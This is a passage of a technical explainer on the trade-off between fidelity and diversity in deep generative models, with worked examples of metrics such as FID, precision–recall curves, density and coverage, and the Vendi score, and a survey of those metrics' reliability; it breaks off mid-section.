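# The trade-off between diversity and fidelity in deep generative models, and what it shows about learning a data distribution

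## What are fidelity and diversity, and when do they conflict?

A deep generative model is a neural network that produces new data, most often images, text or sound, resembling its training data. Researchers judge these models mainly on fidelity, which is how realistic the individual samples are, and diversity, which is how much of the variety in the real data the samples reproduce. A model of dog photographs that produces only flawless golden retrievers facing the camera has high fidelity but low diversity, while one that produces every breed in every pose but often gives the dogs five legs has high diversity but low fidelity. Settings that make single images more convincing usually make the whole set less varied. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, call this trade-off one of the most important aspects of generative models.

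### Learning a distribution from samples

Some dog photographs turn up often, others rarely, and most arrangements of pixels never. The data distribution, P, gives the probability of each possible picture. Nobody can write P down, so engineers use a finite collection of examples from it to train the network, adjusting it to bring its own output probabilities, the model distribution Q, close to P. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph, states the objective as choosing the network's parameters to minimise some measure of the discrepancy between P and Q. A computer must be able to estimate this measure from samples alone.

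The target is P, not the training set. A program that stored the training photographs and returned them at random would produce perfectly realistic dogs, about as varied as the training set, but never a new one. This is why Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, describe the ideal model as faithful and diverse without memorising its training set.

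The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. The support of P includes ordinary dog photographs but not pictures of five-legged dogs. A mode is a cluster of similar outcomes, such as one breed in one kind of pose, though the boundaries between modes are partly a matter of choice because poses shade into each other. Fidelity falls when Q puts probability outside the support of P. Diversity falls when Q gives some modes too little probability or none (mode dropping) and gives too much to others (mode collapse). The two faults can occur separately. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows one model of handwritten digits that produced realistic digits but only some of the ten, and another whose digits were poor but appeared to cover all ten.

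If Q equaled P, a model's samples would be as realistic and as varied as real photographs, because they would occur with the same probabilities. Sajjadi and colleagues proved this for precision and recall, their formal versions of the two qualities. A model reaches the maximum on both at once exactly when Q = P, so only imperfect models face a trade-off between realism and variety.

This argument depends on how fidelity is defined. Some researchers score quality by how probable each sample is under P, and by that measure a model can outscore real data. Suppose P gives one outcome probability 0.7 and another 0.3. Real data then have an average log-probability of −0.61 per sample, while a model that always returns the more common outcome scores higher, at −0.36, despite having no variety. *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*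 (2020) shows that when quality means log-likelihood and diversity means entropy (a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability), the true distribution is one of many optimal trade-offs. The same presumably happens when people rate images for beauty, since a model can beat real photographs by leaving out the dull ones. Fidelity defined as resemblance to real data does not have this problem.

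### Four families of model

Autoregressive models build an item piece by piece, such as a text word by word. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the pieces so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the pieces in an item gives the probability of the whole item, so Q can be computed exactly. Training raises the probability of the training items.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder maps an image to a range of likely values for a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder maps a code back to an image. To generate an image, one draws a random code and decodes it. The exact probability of an image takes too long to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on it. VAE images tend to be blurry.

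Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also consist of two networks. The generator turns random noise into an image in a single pass, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's estimates and adjusting the generator so that its images receive higher estimates. A GAN has no explicit Q, so one can draw images from it but cannot calculate how probable an image is. GAN training is notoriously unstable.

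To train a diffusion model, engineers add noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains, and teach a network to undo the steps. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, with the overall layout appearing before the detail. Lu's textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls diffusion models the driving force behind today's leading generative systems. In a text-to-image model, each denoising step also depends on the user's prompt, so the relevant P is the distribution of real images that fit the prompt.

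The families differ in which fault their training penalises more. Autoregressive models, VAEs and diffusion models are typically trained to maximise likelihood, either exactly or through a bound. This amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(P/Q) over real data, which becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that does occur. Suppose P divides its probability equally between two modes. A model that gives one of them a probability of one in a million has a divergence of about 6.2 (in natural logarithms), roughly nine times the 0.69 of a model that covers both modes evenly but produces rubbish half the time.

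GANs have a different objective. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that, with an ideal discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats P and Q symmetrically. A model that drops one of the two modes entirely therefore scores 0.22, the same as the model whose output is half rubbish. Real training does not reach these idealised objectives, so the arithmetic is at best a partial explanation of how trained models behave. It does fit the folklore, which Sajjadi and colleagues confirmed by experiment, that GANs often produce sharper images but can lose modes, while VAEs produce blurrier images that cover more of them.

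### The Pareto front

When every available model is imperfect, one may have better fidelity and another better diversity, and no single ranking settles which is best. The usual tool for such cases is the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026), which weighs the usefulness of synthetic tables against their privacy risk, says that one option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Moving along the front to a model with higher fidelity therefore means giving up diversity, and vice versa, while a model off the front can be replaced by one that is better on at least one of the two and no worse on the other.

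*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) plots such fronts for several image generators. Astolfi and colleagues varied the settings that alter a trained model's output, such as the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers a diffusion model. They measured every combination and kept the undominated ones. These fronts cover only the models and settings tested, so another model or setting could fall outside them. Astolfi and colleagues leave open whether the trade-offs they observed are fundamental.

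### An example with easy and hard kinds of image

A hypothetical example shows how a trade-off front can arise. Half of the real images are of easy kinds, such as a single object on a plain background, and half are of hard kinds, such as crowds. A model renders the easy kinds correctly 95% of the time and the hard kinds 50% of the time. Its operator can change only the share of samples that are of each kind.

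Here fidelity is the share of correct samples. Diversity is the share of the data's probability that the model matches, which is the sum over all possible images of the smaller of P and Q. Sajjadi and colleagues show that this sum equals one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. We also assume that, within each kind, the correct samples occur in the same proportions as real images.

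With an even mix of easy and hard images, fidelity is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725. Correct easy images make up 0.475 of the output and correct hard images 0.25. Easy and hard images each make up half of the data, and neither share exceeds that half, so both count fully toward diversity, which is also 0.725.

Now the operator raises the share of easy images to 80%. Fidelity rises to 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86. Correct easy images now make up 0.76 of the output, but easy images are only 0.5 of the data, so only 0.5 counts toward diversity. The hard kinds add 0.10, and diversity drops to 0.60. With easy images only, fidelity is 0.95 and diversity is 0.50. Fidelity rises because the model makes fewer of the hard images it often gets wrong, not because it gets better at making either kind.

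If engineers instead improve the model until it renders the hard kinds correctly 90% of the time, an even mix gives 0.925 on both measures.

| Share of samples from easy kinds | Fidelity / diversity, hard kinds 50% correct | Fidelity / diversity, hard kinds 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.725 / 0.725 | 0.925 / 0.925 |
| 80% | 0.86 / 0.60 | 0.94 / 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.95 / 0.50 |

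Going down a column of the table is moving along a front, and going from the middle column to the right-hand one moves the front itself. (Strictly, the even mix sits just inside the front. At 52.6% easy images the original model gets 0.737 on both counts, because the slight tilt makes up for the 5% of easy images that go wrong.)

The improvement also makes the trade-off steeper. Each extra point of fidelity beyond that mix lowers diversity by about 1.1 points for the original model, which many users might accept, but by 18 points for the improved one. If the model rendered both halves equally well, changing the mix would not raise fidelity, and the front would shrink to a single point even though the model still made mistakes. The trade-off in this example therefore comes from the unevenness of the errors, and the average error rate matters less. Real models' correct images also bunch together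 within a kind, so the diversity figures in the table are somewhat too high for them.

Comparing models on realism alone can favor the worse one, as the bottom of the middle column shows. The original model has a fidelity of 0.95 when confined to easy images, and the improved model has 0.925 on an even mix, so judges who looked at one picture at a time would prefer the original.

*Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction outside image generation, between the usefulness of individual generated samples and the diversity of sets of them. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly probable outputs dominate, traces out the combinations of usefulness and diversity that one trained model can reach. The method aims to improve these combinations through further training, so that the generator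 becomes more useful at a given diversity, more diverse at a given usefulness, or both.

### Where the trade-off matters

Diversity hardly matters to someone who wants one picture for a slide, but it matters a great deal when a set of samples has to represent the world. Some computer-vision researchers train classifiers on generated images, and Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found that images from newer, better-looking models made worse training data than images from older ones. Waymo (2026) uses a generative model to test its driving software in simulation on events its cars almost never meet, from a tornado to an elephant. A simulator limited to ordinary traffic could not do this, however realistic it was. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, a framework for deciding when simulated driving tests suffice, note that a realistic generator can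 still cover few situations, and that one producing many failures can keep producing the same kind. More variety is not always better, though. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, warns that models tuned for diversity may generate scenarios that break physical laws. In images of people and places, low diversity can become stereotyping. Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, generated 160,000 images of everyday things in 16 countries. Of the car pictures, 77% of those for Nigeria showed a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those for the United States showed a paved one. They used no reference set of real photographs, so the figures show that the output is narrow but not how far it differs from actual Nigerian roads. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that all the models it covers over-represented faces under 40 when the prompt specified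 no demographic group, and that most over-represented faces that looked White. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026), faces with darker skin also resembled one another more than lighter ones did, though for one of the models the comparison rested on only 40 dark-skinned images.

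## How are fidelity and diversity measured?

The usual measures compare real and generated samples to estimate how the data distribution P and the model distribution Q differ. For images, researchers usually pass each sample through a pretrained network and use the outputs of one inner layer as its coordinates in a feature space, where images that look alike should lie close together. They rarely compare raw pixels, because shifting a photograph one pixel to the left changes most of its pixel values but leaves it looking the same.

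### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced what became the most popular score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The features come from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet collection. Averaging the features of the generated images gives a mean, m. Their covariance matrix, C, records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The real images give m_r and C_r in the same way. FID treats both clouds of points as Gaussians (bell curves in many dimensions) and computes the distance between them:

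FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and the score is zero when the means and covariances are equal. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each evaluation, which is still a common choice.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m − m_r)² + (s − s_r)², where s is the standard deviation. This case shows that two models with different faults can have the same FID. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 has too little variety, and its FID is 0.25. A model with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 produces values that real images seldom take, and its FID is also 0.25.

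Sajjadi and colleagues found the same thing with real pictures. They used images from five classes of a labelled collection as the reference and compared them with sets containing fewer or more classes. A set with one class missing and a set with one extra class got similar FIDs. The two GANs of handwritten digits described above both had an FID of 49, although one made realistic images that missed part of the data and the other covered the data with poor images.

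FID also doesn't weigh poor fidelity against missing variety in a way most users would choose. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compared several versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. One version made good faces of limited variety and another made varied faces that were nearly all broken, yet their FIDs were almost equal. FID can also understate missing variety. A GAN called BigGAN had a good FID on pictures of lemons and broccoli although it missed much of their variation, because these classes vary little to begin with and so the distance stays small. A falling FID is decent evidence that a model has improved in some way, but it doesn't show where the model lies on a fidelity–diversity front.

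### The precision–recall curve

Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single number with a curve of precision against recall. The model's distribution Q has precision α at recall β with respect to the real distribution P if some distribution μ makes up a share α of Q and a share β of P. The rest of Q counts as noise, and the rest of P counts as missed.

Many choices of μ are possible, and each gives its own pair of values. The best pairs follow from a formula with one parameter, λ, which can be any positive number:

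α(λ) = Σ min(λP, Q)  and  β(λ) = α(λ)/λ

The sum runs over all possible outcomes. Raising λ favours precision and lowering it favours recall.

Suppose real dog photographs show beagles, collies, poodles and terriers, each with probability 0.25. A model produces beagles with probability 0.5, collies with 0.3 and five-legged dogs with 0.2, and never produces poodles or terriers. At λ = 1, the smaller of P and Q is 0.25 for beagles, 0.25 for collies and zero for everything else, so precision and recall are both 0.5. At λ = 2, the doubled P is 0.5 for each breed, so the minimum is 0.5 for beagles and 0.3 for collies. This gives a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.8/2 = 0.4.

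| λ | Precision α(λ) | Recall β(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The maximum precision is 0.8, the share of the model's output that falls within the support of P. The maximum recall is 0.5, the share of real photographs that falls within the support of Q. Most people now use "precision" and "recall" to mean these two maximum values.

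No point on this curve reaches 0.8 and 0.5 together, because the model makes too many beagles relative to collies. If it produced beagles and collies with probability 0.4 each, and still produced five-legged dogs with probability 0.2, the end values would not change but the curve would pass through (0.8, 0.5), at λ = 1.6. So uneven weighting among the modes a model covers changes the middle of the curve but not its end values.

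This curve differs from the Pareto fronts of the previous section, although its outer edge is also a Pareto frontier in the mathematical sense. The curve describes one fixed model against one data distribution, and moving along it doesn't change the images. A front in the earlier sense comes from many models or settings, each with its own Q and hence its own precision–recall curve. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues drew such a front when they saved StyleGAN at many moments during training, computed one precision and one recall for each saved version, and kept the undominated ones.

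To apply the formula to real images, which don't fall into five outcomes with known probabilities, Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the real and generated images in Inception's feature space, sorted them into 20 clusters with the k-means algorithm, and used the share of each set in each cluster. Because the clustering is partly random, they averaged the results of several runs. To compare hundreds of models, they reduced each curve to two numbers, F₈ and F₁/₈. Each is the highest weighted average of precision and recall anywhere on the curve, with F₈ heavily favoring recall and F₁/₈ precision. For the dog model, F₈ is 0.50 and F₁/₈ is 0.79, close to the values at the ends of its curve.

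Clustering can make the precision score misleading. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the method on four versions of StyleGAN, including one with heavy truncation. Truncation keeps the generator's random inputs near their average, which yields good but similar faces. The heavily truncated version should therefore have had high precision, but the method gave it the lowest precision of the four. The researchers suspect that the near-identical faces formed clusters that contained no real images.

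### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues went back to the two end values and estimated the supports directly. Their "improved" precision and recall work as follows.

1. Draw equal numbers of real and generated images and turn each into a point in feature space.
2. Around each real point, draw a ball that just reaches its kth nearest real neighbour. Together these balls stand in for the support of P.
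3. Precision is the share of generated points that lie in at least one of the balls. A point on the edge counts as inside.
4. For recall, swap the roles: draw the balls around generated points, out to their kth nearest generated neighbour, and take the share of real points that lie in at least one.

The balls are small where points are dense and large where they are sparse, so the method needs no fixed scale. Large values of k overestimate the support and raise both scores, while small values leave holes in it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, after finding that the scores then rarely reached 0 or 1.

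The method handles isolated points poorly, because the ball around an isolated point must be large to reach a neighbour. Naeem and colleagues pointed out that generated sets contain many such points, since models make many odd images unlike any others, and that the ball around each one can enclose a large region of feature space that the model doesn't really fill. They proposed two replacement metrics that use balls around real points only.

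Density is a variant of precision that counts how many of the balls around real points contain each generated point, rather than only checking whether any does. It averages this count over the generated points and divides by k. A generated point adds more to the score in a crowded region of real points than beside a lone outlier, and the score can exceed 1. Coverage, which replaces recall, is the share of real points whose ball contains at least one generated point.

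For example, suppose k = 1 and the real points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Each of the first four points is at distance 1 from its nearest neighbour, so their balls are the intervals from −1 to 1, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. The point at 10 is at distance 7 from its nearest neighbour, the point at 3, so its ball runs from 3 to 17.

A model now generates 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Each of these points is 0.1 from its nearest neighbour, and the balls around them contain only one real point, the one at 1. Recall is therefore 1/5, or 0.2. Coverage is 3/5, or 0.6, because the balls around the real points 0, 1 and 2 each contain a generated point. The ball around 0 counts because 1.0 lies on its edge.

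Adding one stray generated point at 12 raises recall to 0.8. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 1.2, so its ball has radius 10.8 and contains the real points 2, 3 and 10. Coverage also rises to 0.8, because 12 falls within the wide ball around the real outlier at 10. If the stray point is at 30 instead, far from every real point, recall still rises to 0.8 but coverage stays at 0.6.

| Generated points | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
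|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 2.33 | 0.6 |
| the same and 12 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.8 |
| the same and 30 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.75 | 0.6 |

So one bad sample can quadruple recall in this example, but it can raise coverage only if it lands near real points that the model had missed. Coverage still depends on outliers in the real data, as the point at 12 shows, but those outliers are the same for every model.

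Another advantage of density and coverage is that their expected values for a perfect model are known. If P and Q are identical, a generated point falls in any given real ball with probability k/N, where N is the number of real points. Summing over the N balls and dividing by k gives an expected density of exactly 1. For coverage, suppose all the other points, real and generated, are ranked by their distance from a given real point. That point's ball contains no generated point only if the k nearest are all real. With equal and large numbers of real and generated points, this happens with probability about (1/2)^k, so the expected coverage is about 1 − (1/2)^k. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and 10,000 images of each kind, which gives a perfect model an expected coverage of about 0.969. They found no such simple expression for improved precision and recall, whose values for a perfect model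 vary with the data.

By the same reasoning, a perfect model would average a coverage of only 3/7, or 0.43, in the example on the line, where k = 1 and there are five real points and three generated ones. The collapsed model's coverage of 0.6 is higher than that, so the example shows how the arithmetic works but can't be used to judge the model.

### Typical and untypical samples

Ordinary precision counts any generated image inside the support of P as a full success, however odd the image is and however often the model produces it. In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) refined precision and recall to take into account how typical a sample is. They define the α-support of a distribution as the smallest region that holds a share α of its probability. For dog photographs and α = 0.9, this region leaves out the least typical tenth of the photographs.

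α-precision is then the share of generated samples that fall in the α-support of P, and β-recall is the share of real samples that fall in the β-support of Q. Both α and β run from 0 to 1, so each score is a curve, which ends at ordinary precision or recall. (This α is a chosen level, unlike the α(λ) of Sajjadi and colleagues, which is a result.) If Q equals P, then 90% of the generated samples fall in the region that holds the most typical 90% of real ones, and likewise at every other level. Alaa and colleagues proved the converse too: both curves are straight diagonal lines only if the two distributions are the same. To get one number, they measure how far a curve strays from the diagonal. The integrated α-precision is 1 − 2∫|P_α − α| dα, where P_α is the α-precision at level α, and integrated β-recall has the same form.

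The integrated score measures more than fidelity, because it also falls when a model's images are too typical. A model that always returns the single most typical real photograph has an α-precision of 1 at every level above zero, so the integral is 1/2 and the integrated score is 0, although its ordinary precision is perfect. A model that returns only images unlike any real photograph also scores 0. A setting that makes images more typical can therefore raise ordinary precision and lower integrated α-precision, so a trade-off plotted with one measure may not appear with the other.

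To estimate these regions, Alaa and colleagues train an additional network that packs the real data into a ball around a centre. The α-support is the smaller ball around the same centre that holds a share α of the real points. For β-recall, they take the share β of generated points closest to the average of all generated points. A real point counts as covered if at least one of these generated points lies within its nearest-neighbour ball, much as in coverage.

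In one test of the scores, more and more of the digits 1 to 9 in a set of 10,000 generated digits were replaced with zeros. Ordinary precision and recall did not change until only zeros were left, whereas integrated β-recall fell throughout. In another test, four generators produced synthetic records modelled on 99,557 Brazilian COVID patients, and a simple model was trained on each set to predict deaths among real patients. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.79 when trained on the set that integrated α-precision ranked highest, and 0.55 when trained on the set that ordinary precision ranked highest. This result comes from only four generators and one dataset, but it fits the reasoning behind the scores, since a predictor does worse when its training data has the right kinds of patient in the wrong proportions.

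Alaa and colleagues added a third score, authenticity, to detect copying. A generated sample counts as a likely copy if it lies closer to some training example than any other training example does. The program that returns its training photographs at random would do very well on every other measure described so far.

### Precision and recall as classification errors

By 2025 there were half a dozen nearest-neighbour scores with no common theory. Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, supplied one by building on a result of Simon, Webster and Rabin (2019), in *Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation*. Simon and colleagues had extended the precision–recall curve from finite lists of outcomes to arbitrary distributions, and had shown that each point on it answers a question about telling real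 samples from generated ones. Take a classifier that labels every image "real" or "generated", and add up two error rates:

λ × (share of real images labelled "generated") + (share of generated images labelled "real")

α(λ) is the lowest total that any classifier can reach. Intuitively, the more mistakes even the best classifier must make, the more alike the two distributions are.

For the dog model at λ = 1, the best strategy is to label beagles, collies and five-legged dogs "generated" and the other two breeds "real". This mislabels half of the real photographs and none of the generated ones, so the total is 0.5, as before. At λ = 2, mislabeling a real photograph counts twice as much, so the best strategy is to label only the five-legged dogs "generated". This mislabels 80% of the model's output and gives a total of 0.8.

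Simon and colleagues trained a neural network for each point on the curve, which is slow. Sykes and colleagues instead classify each image by finding its k nearest neighbours among the real and generated images together and comparing how many are of each kind. Varying the threshold for this comparison gives a family of classifiers, and the best one at each λ gives the estimate. Sykes and colleagues recommend using half of the images to define the classifiers and the other half to measure their errors, and increasing k with the sample size, to about its square root. For 10,000 images, this means k = 100 rather than the usual 3 or 5. They proved that, with the data split this way, the expected estimate approaches the true curve as the sample grows, provided that k also grows but more slowly.

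In this framework, improved precision, coverage and several later scores are all estimates of the curve's end values, made with different classifiers. Sykes and colleagues think the end values are the wrong target. Two Gaussians with different centres both give some probability to every outcome, so their greatest precision and greatest recall equal 1 no matter how far apart the centres are. In another of their examples, P is white noise and Q is one picture of a dog with a little noise added. White noise could produce any image, so the dog pictures have perfect precision. The end values depend on the extreme tails of both distributions, where a finite sample gives the least information.

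They prefer to report the whole curve, or a summary that avoids its ends, such as the precision at a recall of 0.05. The area under the curve is less suitable, because a precise but narrow model and a varied but imprecise one can have the same area. The argument against the end values seems right to me in theory, but estimates from a few thousand points do not behave like the theoretical end values, and published comparisons of image models still mostly use these estimates. No estimator was best in all of the experiments by Sykes and colleagues. For mixtures of Gaussians in 64 dimensions, coverage and their own method came close to the true curve, while the extended version of improved precision and recall missed its middle part. In other set-ups the order was reversed.

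### Diversity without reference data

All the scores above need real images for comparison. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) proposed a diversity measure that needs only the samples and a function that rates the similarity of any two of them from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The idea comes from ecology, where researchers express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species.

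The similarities between n samples fill an n × n table, K. Dividing it by n and computing its eigenvalues gives n numbers, w₁ to wₙ, which are never negative and add up to 1. If the samples fall into groups that have nothing in common, with identical items inside each group, the non-zero eigenvalues are simply the groups' shares of the total. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi = exp(−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ)

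The Vendi Score of n samples is 1 if they are all identical and n if no two have anything in common. Friedman and Dieng describe a set of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, where the two kinds share neither shape nor colour. The eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, which give a score of 1.38, so the set is about as diverse as 1.38 completely different items. An even split would score 2. Two items with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25 and score 1.75.

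The Rényi kernel entropy score (RKE) is a close relative that uses squares in place of logarithms:

RKE = 1/Σ wᵢ² = 1/(average squared similarity over all pairs)

The average includes each sample paired with itself. RKE is 1.22 for the diamonds and squares. The second form of the formula uses only the table of similarities and doesn't require computing eigenvalues, which *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) gives as an advantage of RKE for large samples.

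The Vendi and RKE scores belong to one family, with a parameter called the order that is 1 for Vendi and 2 for RKE. Lower orders give more weight to rare items. For the diamonds and squares, the score is 1.90 at order 0.1, close to the true count of two kinds, and 1.11 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because they are sensitive to rare items, and infinite order for detecting duplicates and memorised images.

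A simpler alternative is the average dissimilarity between pairs of items, but it rises less and less as more kinds are added. When the kinds are equally common and completely different, going from two to four to eight raises it from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 diversity measures on simulated points and texts. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread over them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Average pairwise dissimilarity did worse than several alternatives on all three. The Vendi score combines the three into one number, as the small examples above show, so two sets can reach the same score in different ways.

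Neither score depends on realism. A generator that produced a hundred completely different kinds of meaningless images in equal numbers would have a Vendi score of 100, and adding five-legged dogs to a set of normal ones would usually raise the set's score. Friedman and Dieng therefore say that the Vendi score should be used alongside a measure of quality. The Vendi score also has no target value. A score of 100 might be too low or too high for a given kind of image, so it has to be compared with the score of an equal number of real images, since the score grows with the size of the sample.

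The Vendi score can detect a lack of variety within modes. Friedman and Dieng applied it to GANs that produced every class of a labelled dataset, and so would get a perfect score from counting classes, and found that some were still less diverse than the data.

### Feature spaces and sample sizes

Every score in this section depends on the network that supplies the features, because differences between samples that its features don't capture can't affect the scores. Inception learned its features from ImageNet's labels, CLIP from matching images with their captions, and DINOv2 from images without labels. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, and got similar results with Inception. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) uses DINOv2, following Stein and colleagues. For data unlike photographs, such as handwritten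 digits or sound spectrograms, Naeem and colleagues found that a network with random, untrained weights gave more sensible scores than one trained on ImageNet.

Sykes and colleagues generated 40,000 images with the prompt "butterfly" and compared them with 40,000 from "blue butterfly", using DINOv2 features. The second set should cover only part of the variety in the first. Both measures of diversity were low, but improved recall was 0.21 and coverage was 0.42. Both figures depend on the features retaining colour, pose and background, which distinguish the two sets. There is no true value to compare against for these images, so the experiment can't show which figure is better.

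The scores also come with different customary settings.

| Score | Balls drawn around | Customary settings |
|---|---|---|
| FID | none | 50,000 generated images |
| Improved precision | real points | k = 3, 50,000 images of each kind |
| Improved recall | generated points | k = 3, 50,000 images of each kind |
| Density and coverage | real points | k = 5, 10,000 images of each kind |
| Vendi score | none | up to about 20,000 images |

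Computing time limits how many samples the Vendi score can use. The time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the number of samples, and Farnia and colleagues put the practical limit near 20,000 samples for the kind of similarity function they use. Friedman and Dieng show that with a simpler function, the dot product of feature vectors, the score takes about as much computation as FID.

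For precision and recall, the more basic limit is the number of features per image: 2,048 for Inception, 4,096 for VGG-16 and 384 for the version of DINOv2 that Sykes and colleagues used. They proved an upper bound on the average error of one estimator of the precision-recall curve, which shrinks only as 1/N^(1/(d+2)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. In 64 dimensions, halving the bound takes 2⁶⁶ times as many samples, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. The bound covers the worst case over a broad class of distributions, and real features probably vary in far fewer directions than their number suggests, so actual errors may be much smaller. But nobody can collect enough images to eliminate the problem, and a precision or recall value means little unless it is reported with the network, k and sample size used to compute it.

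## How far can the measurements be trusted?

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures on artificial data, where they knew the right answers, and concluded that all of them are flawed. They began with six properties that a good measure should have:

- Purpose: it gives interpretable information about how real and generated data differ, measures something of direct practical interest, or stands in for something that is impractical to measure.
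- Hyperparameters: it has few adjustable settings, and their effects are clear.
- Data: it needs no more real data than people have. Räisä and colleagues set the limit at 1,000 points.
- Bounds: it has a clear lowest and highest value.
- Invariance: it stays the same when both datasets change in a way that leaves their quality alone, such as a switch from metres to feet.
- Computation: it runs in a reasonable time.

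Fifteen set-ups test the first five properties. In one, the real data come from a Gaussian and the generated data from a second Gaussian whose centre moves past the first. The test of purpose is that a score should rise as the two approach and fall as they separate. The test of bounds is that it should come within 0.05 of 1 when they coincide and within 0.05 of 0 when they are farthest apart. A measure passes a test only if it succeeds in all of 1, 8 and 64 dimensions. Each measure gets 30 results, and the total passes are as follows.

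| Pair of measures | Fidelity measure, passes out of 30 | Diversity measure, passes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved precision and recall | 11 | 9 |
| Density and coverage | 18 | 13 |
| Integrated α-precision and β-recall | 11 | 9 |
| Precision cover and recall cover | 10 | 13 |
| Symmetric precision and recall | 10 | 9 |
| Probabilistic precision and recall | 13 | 10 |

(Precision cover and recall cover count a ball only if it holds several points. The probabilistic pair replaces the in-or-out decision with a graded one.)

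These totals are a crude guide. A miss by 0.01 in one dimension counts as a failure, and some set-ups, such as the one comparing whole numbers with continuous ones, matter mainly for tabular data. Räisä and colleagues do not claim that a measure must pass every test to be useful.

The failures on bounds make fidelity–diversity plots harder to interpret, because the axes have no fixed scale. In two set-ups, density reached about 200, although a perfect model would have scored about 1. In 64 dimensions, the best attainable integrated α-precision was about 0.5, a value that indicates poor data in fewer dimensions.

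All twelve measures also failed the data test. In this test, the two distributions are uniform on cubes with sides of length 1, shifted so that 20% of their volume overlaps, so precision and recall should both be 0.2. No measure had settled by 1,000 points, and many still changed at around 10,000. Räisä and colleagues suspect that the geometry of high dimensions is the cause. In 64 dimensions, a shift of 0.025 along each side leaves only 20% of the volume overlapping, because 0.975⁶⁴ is about 0.2. The shift moves each point by a distance of only 0.2, while two random points in the cube are about 3.3 apart, so measures that use nearest-neighbour balls can hardly detect it.

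A similar problem arises when the two distributions differ greatly in one dimension and not at all in a thousand others, and every measure failed this check. A gap of six standard deviations in one dimension adds only 36 to the squared distance between two samples, which is already about 2,000. A fifth leg on a dog may be a defect of this kind, obvious to a person but affecting only a few of the features.

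### Modes that vanish and modes that fade

A model can lose variety in two ways, and improved recall detects only one of them well. In the benchmark, the real data form ten equally common clusters. In sequential dropping, the model loses whole clusters one at a time. In simultaneous dropping, nine clusters shrink together until only the tenth is left.

Recall falls as it should under sequential dropping, because a cluster that disappears has no generated balls left to cover its real points. Under simultaneous dropping, the model might still make ten samples in a cluster where it should make a hundred. Those ten lie farther apart, so the ball around each one grows to take in about ten times as much of the cluster, which offsets the tenfold drop in the number of balls. Recall therefore stays high until the cluster is almost empty.

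Coverage passes both checks because its balls are around real points and do not grow. But it reacts late. Suppose that a model makes a fraction f of the samples it should make in some region. By the ranking argument that gave 1 − (1/2)^k for a perfect model, the expected coverage there is 1 − (1/(1 + f))^k. With k = 5:

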